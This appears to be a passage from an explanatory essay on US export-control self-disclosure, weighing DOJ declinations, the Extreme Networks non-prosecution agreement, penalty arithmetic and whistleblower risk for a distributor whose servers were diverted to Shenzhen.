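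The Bosch declination is weak evidence of how prosecutors would treat a company with a guilty employee. Rosenbaum and colleagues report that Bosch's violations were not willful, and if so, prosecutors had little basis for criminal charges. Better evidence is the division's 2024 declination for the laboratory supplier MilliporeSigma, its first under its old policy. MilliporeSigma salesperson Gregory Muñoz went to prison for helping to divert the company's products to China. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that in 2025 the division also declined to prosecute a NASA contractor that had disclosed an employee's export violations. In both cases the company reported an employee's crime, which is close to the distributor's situation if a salesperson knew about Shenzhen.

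Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, sold equipment and services to a Russian weapons manufacturer and went to prosecutors when press coverage was imminent. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the company didn't get a declination because it disclosed too late. In October 2026 it accepted a non-prosecution agreement and paid about $976,000, half as a fine and half as forfeiture. Appel's *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations* (2026) puts the total penalties, including the Treasury Department's share, at more than $2.5 million. The company still avoided a conviction, so a late disclosure can be much better than none.

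### Why a company may stay silent

Silence can look cheaper if the government is unlikely to find out. Suppose the distributor would pay $10 million if it disclosed, the ceiling for an ordinary disclosed case, and $20 million if it stayed silent and got caught. Silence then costs less on average if the chance of getting caught is below 50 percent. If BIS would treat the undisclosed case as egregious and impose $40 million, that threshold falls to 25 percent. If the distributor expected to pay only GlobalFoundries' 3 percent after disclosing, disclosure would be cheaper at almost any realistic chance of detection. Heavier penalties for companies that disclose make silence more attractive to other companies, and Troutman Pepper Locke warns that more of them may then handle violations internally.

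These figures leave out the cost of a five-year review, which may uncover violations nobody suspected, and the risk of shareholder lawsuits. They also leave out the personal interests of the people making the decision. The Department of Justice's *Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), the letter setting out that declination, does not protect individuals and lets prosecutors reopen the case if they learn something that changes their assessment. A sales director who approved the Malaysian order might rather let the company risk a $40 million penalty than have it immediately make a disclosure that names him. The department leaves individuals exposed on purpose, because it wants companies to help prosecute them, but the resulting conflict of interest is a good reason to leave the decision to directors who had no part in the sale.

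The government's answer is partly that a violation is harder to hide than it looks. The technician, the reseller and the customer in Shenzhen all know about the repair request. Any of them could talk to investigators, and whistleblower rewards would give the technician a strong reason to. Export Compliance Daily reported that in the year after BIS introduced some of its disclosure incentives, disclosures of serious violations rose by 30 percent and industry tips about other companies rose by 20 percent. The figures come from BIS and do not prove that the incentives caused the increases, but they suggest that a company that stays silent also risks being reported by its competitors.

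Staying silent can also lead to new violations. The distributor would still have to refuse repairs and parts for the diverted servers. Its export declaration named Malaysia as the destination, so BIS could argue that the distributor must report the diversion under the duty to correct outdated statements, even though disclosure is officially voluntary.

This distributor has fairly strong reasons to tell both agencies. The evidence is a serial number that several people outside the company have seen, and any criminal exposure is much easier to limit before an investigation starts. The reasons are weaker for a company that finds an old, small mistake in its own files that outsiders are unlikely to notice. BIS would probably close that matter with a warning letter, but the company would have to pay for a review to find out.
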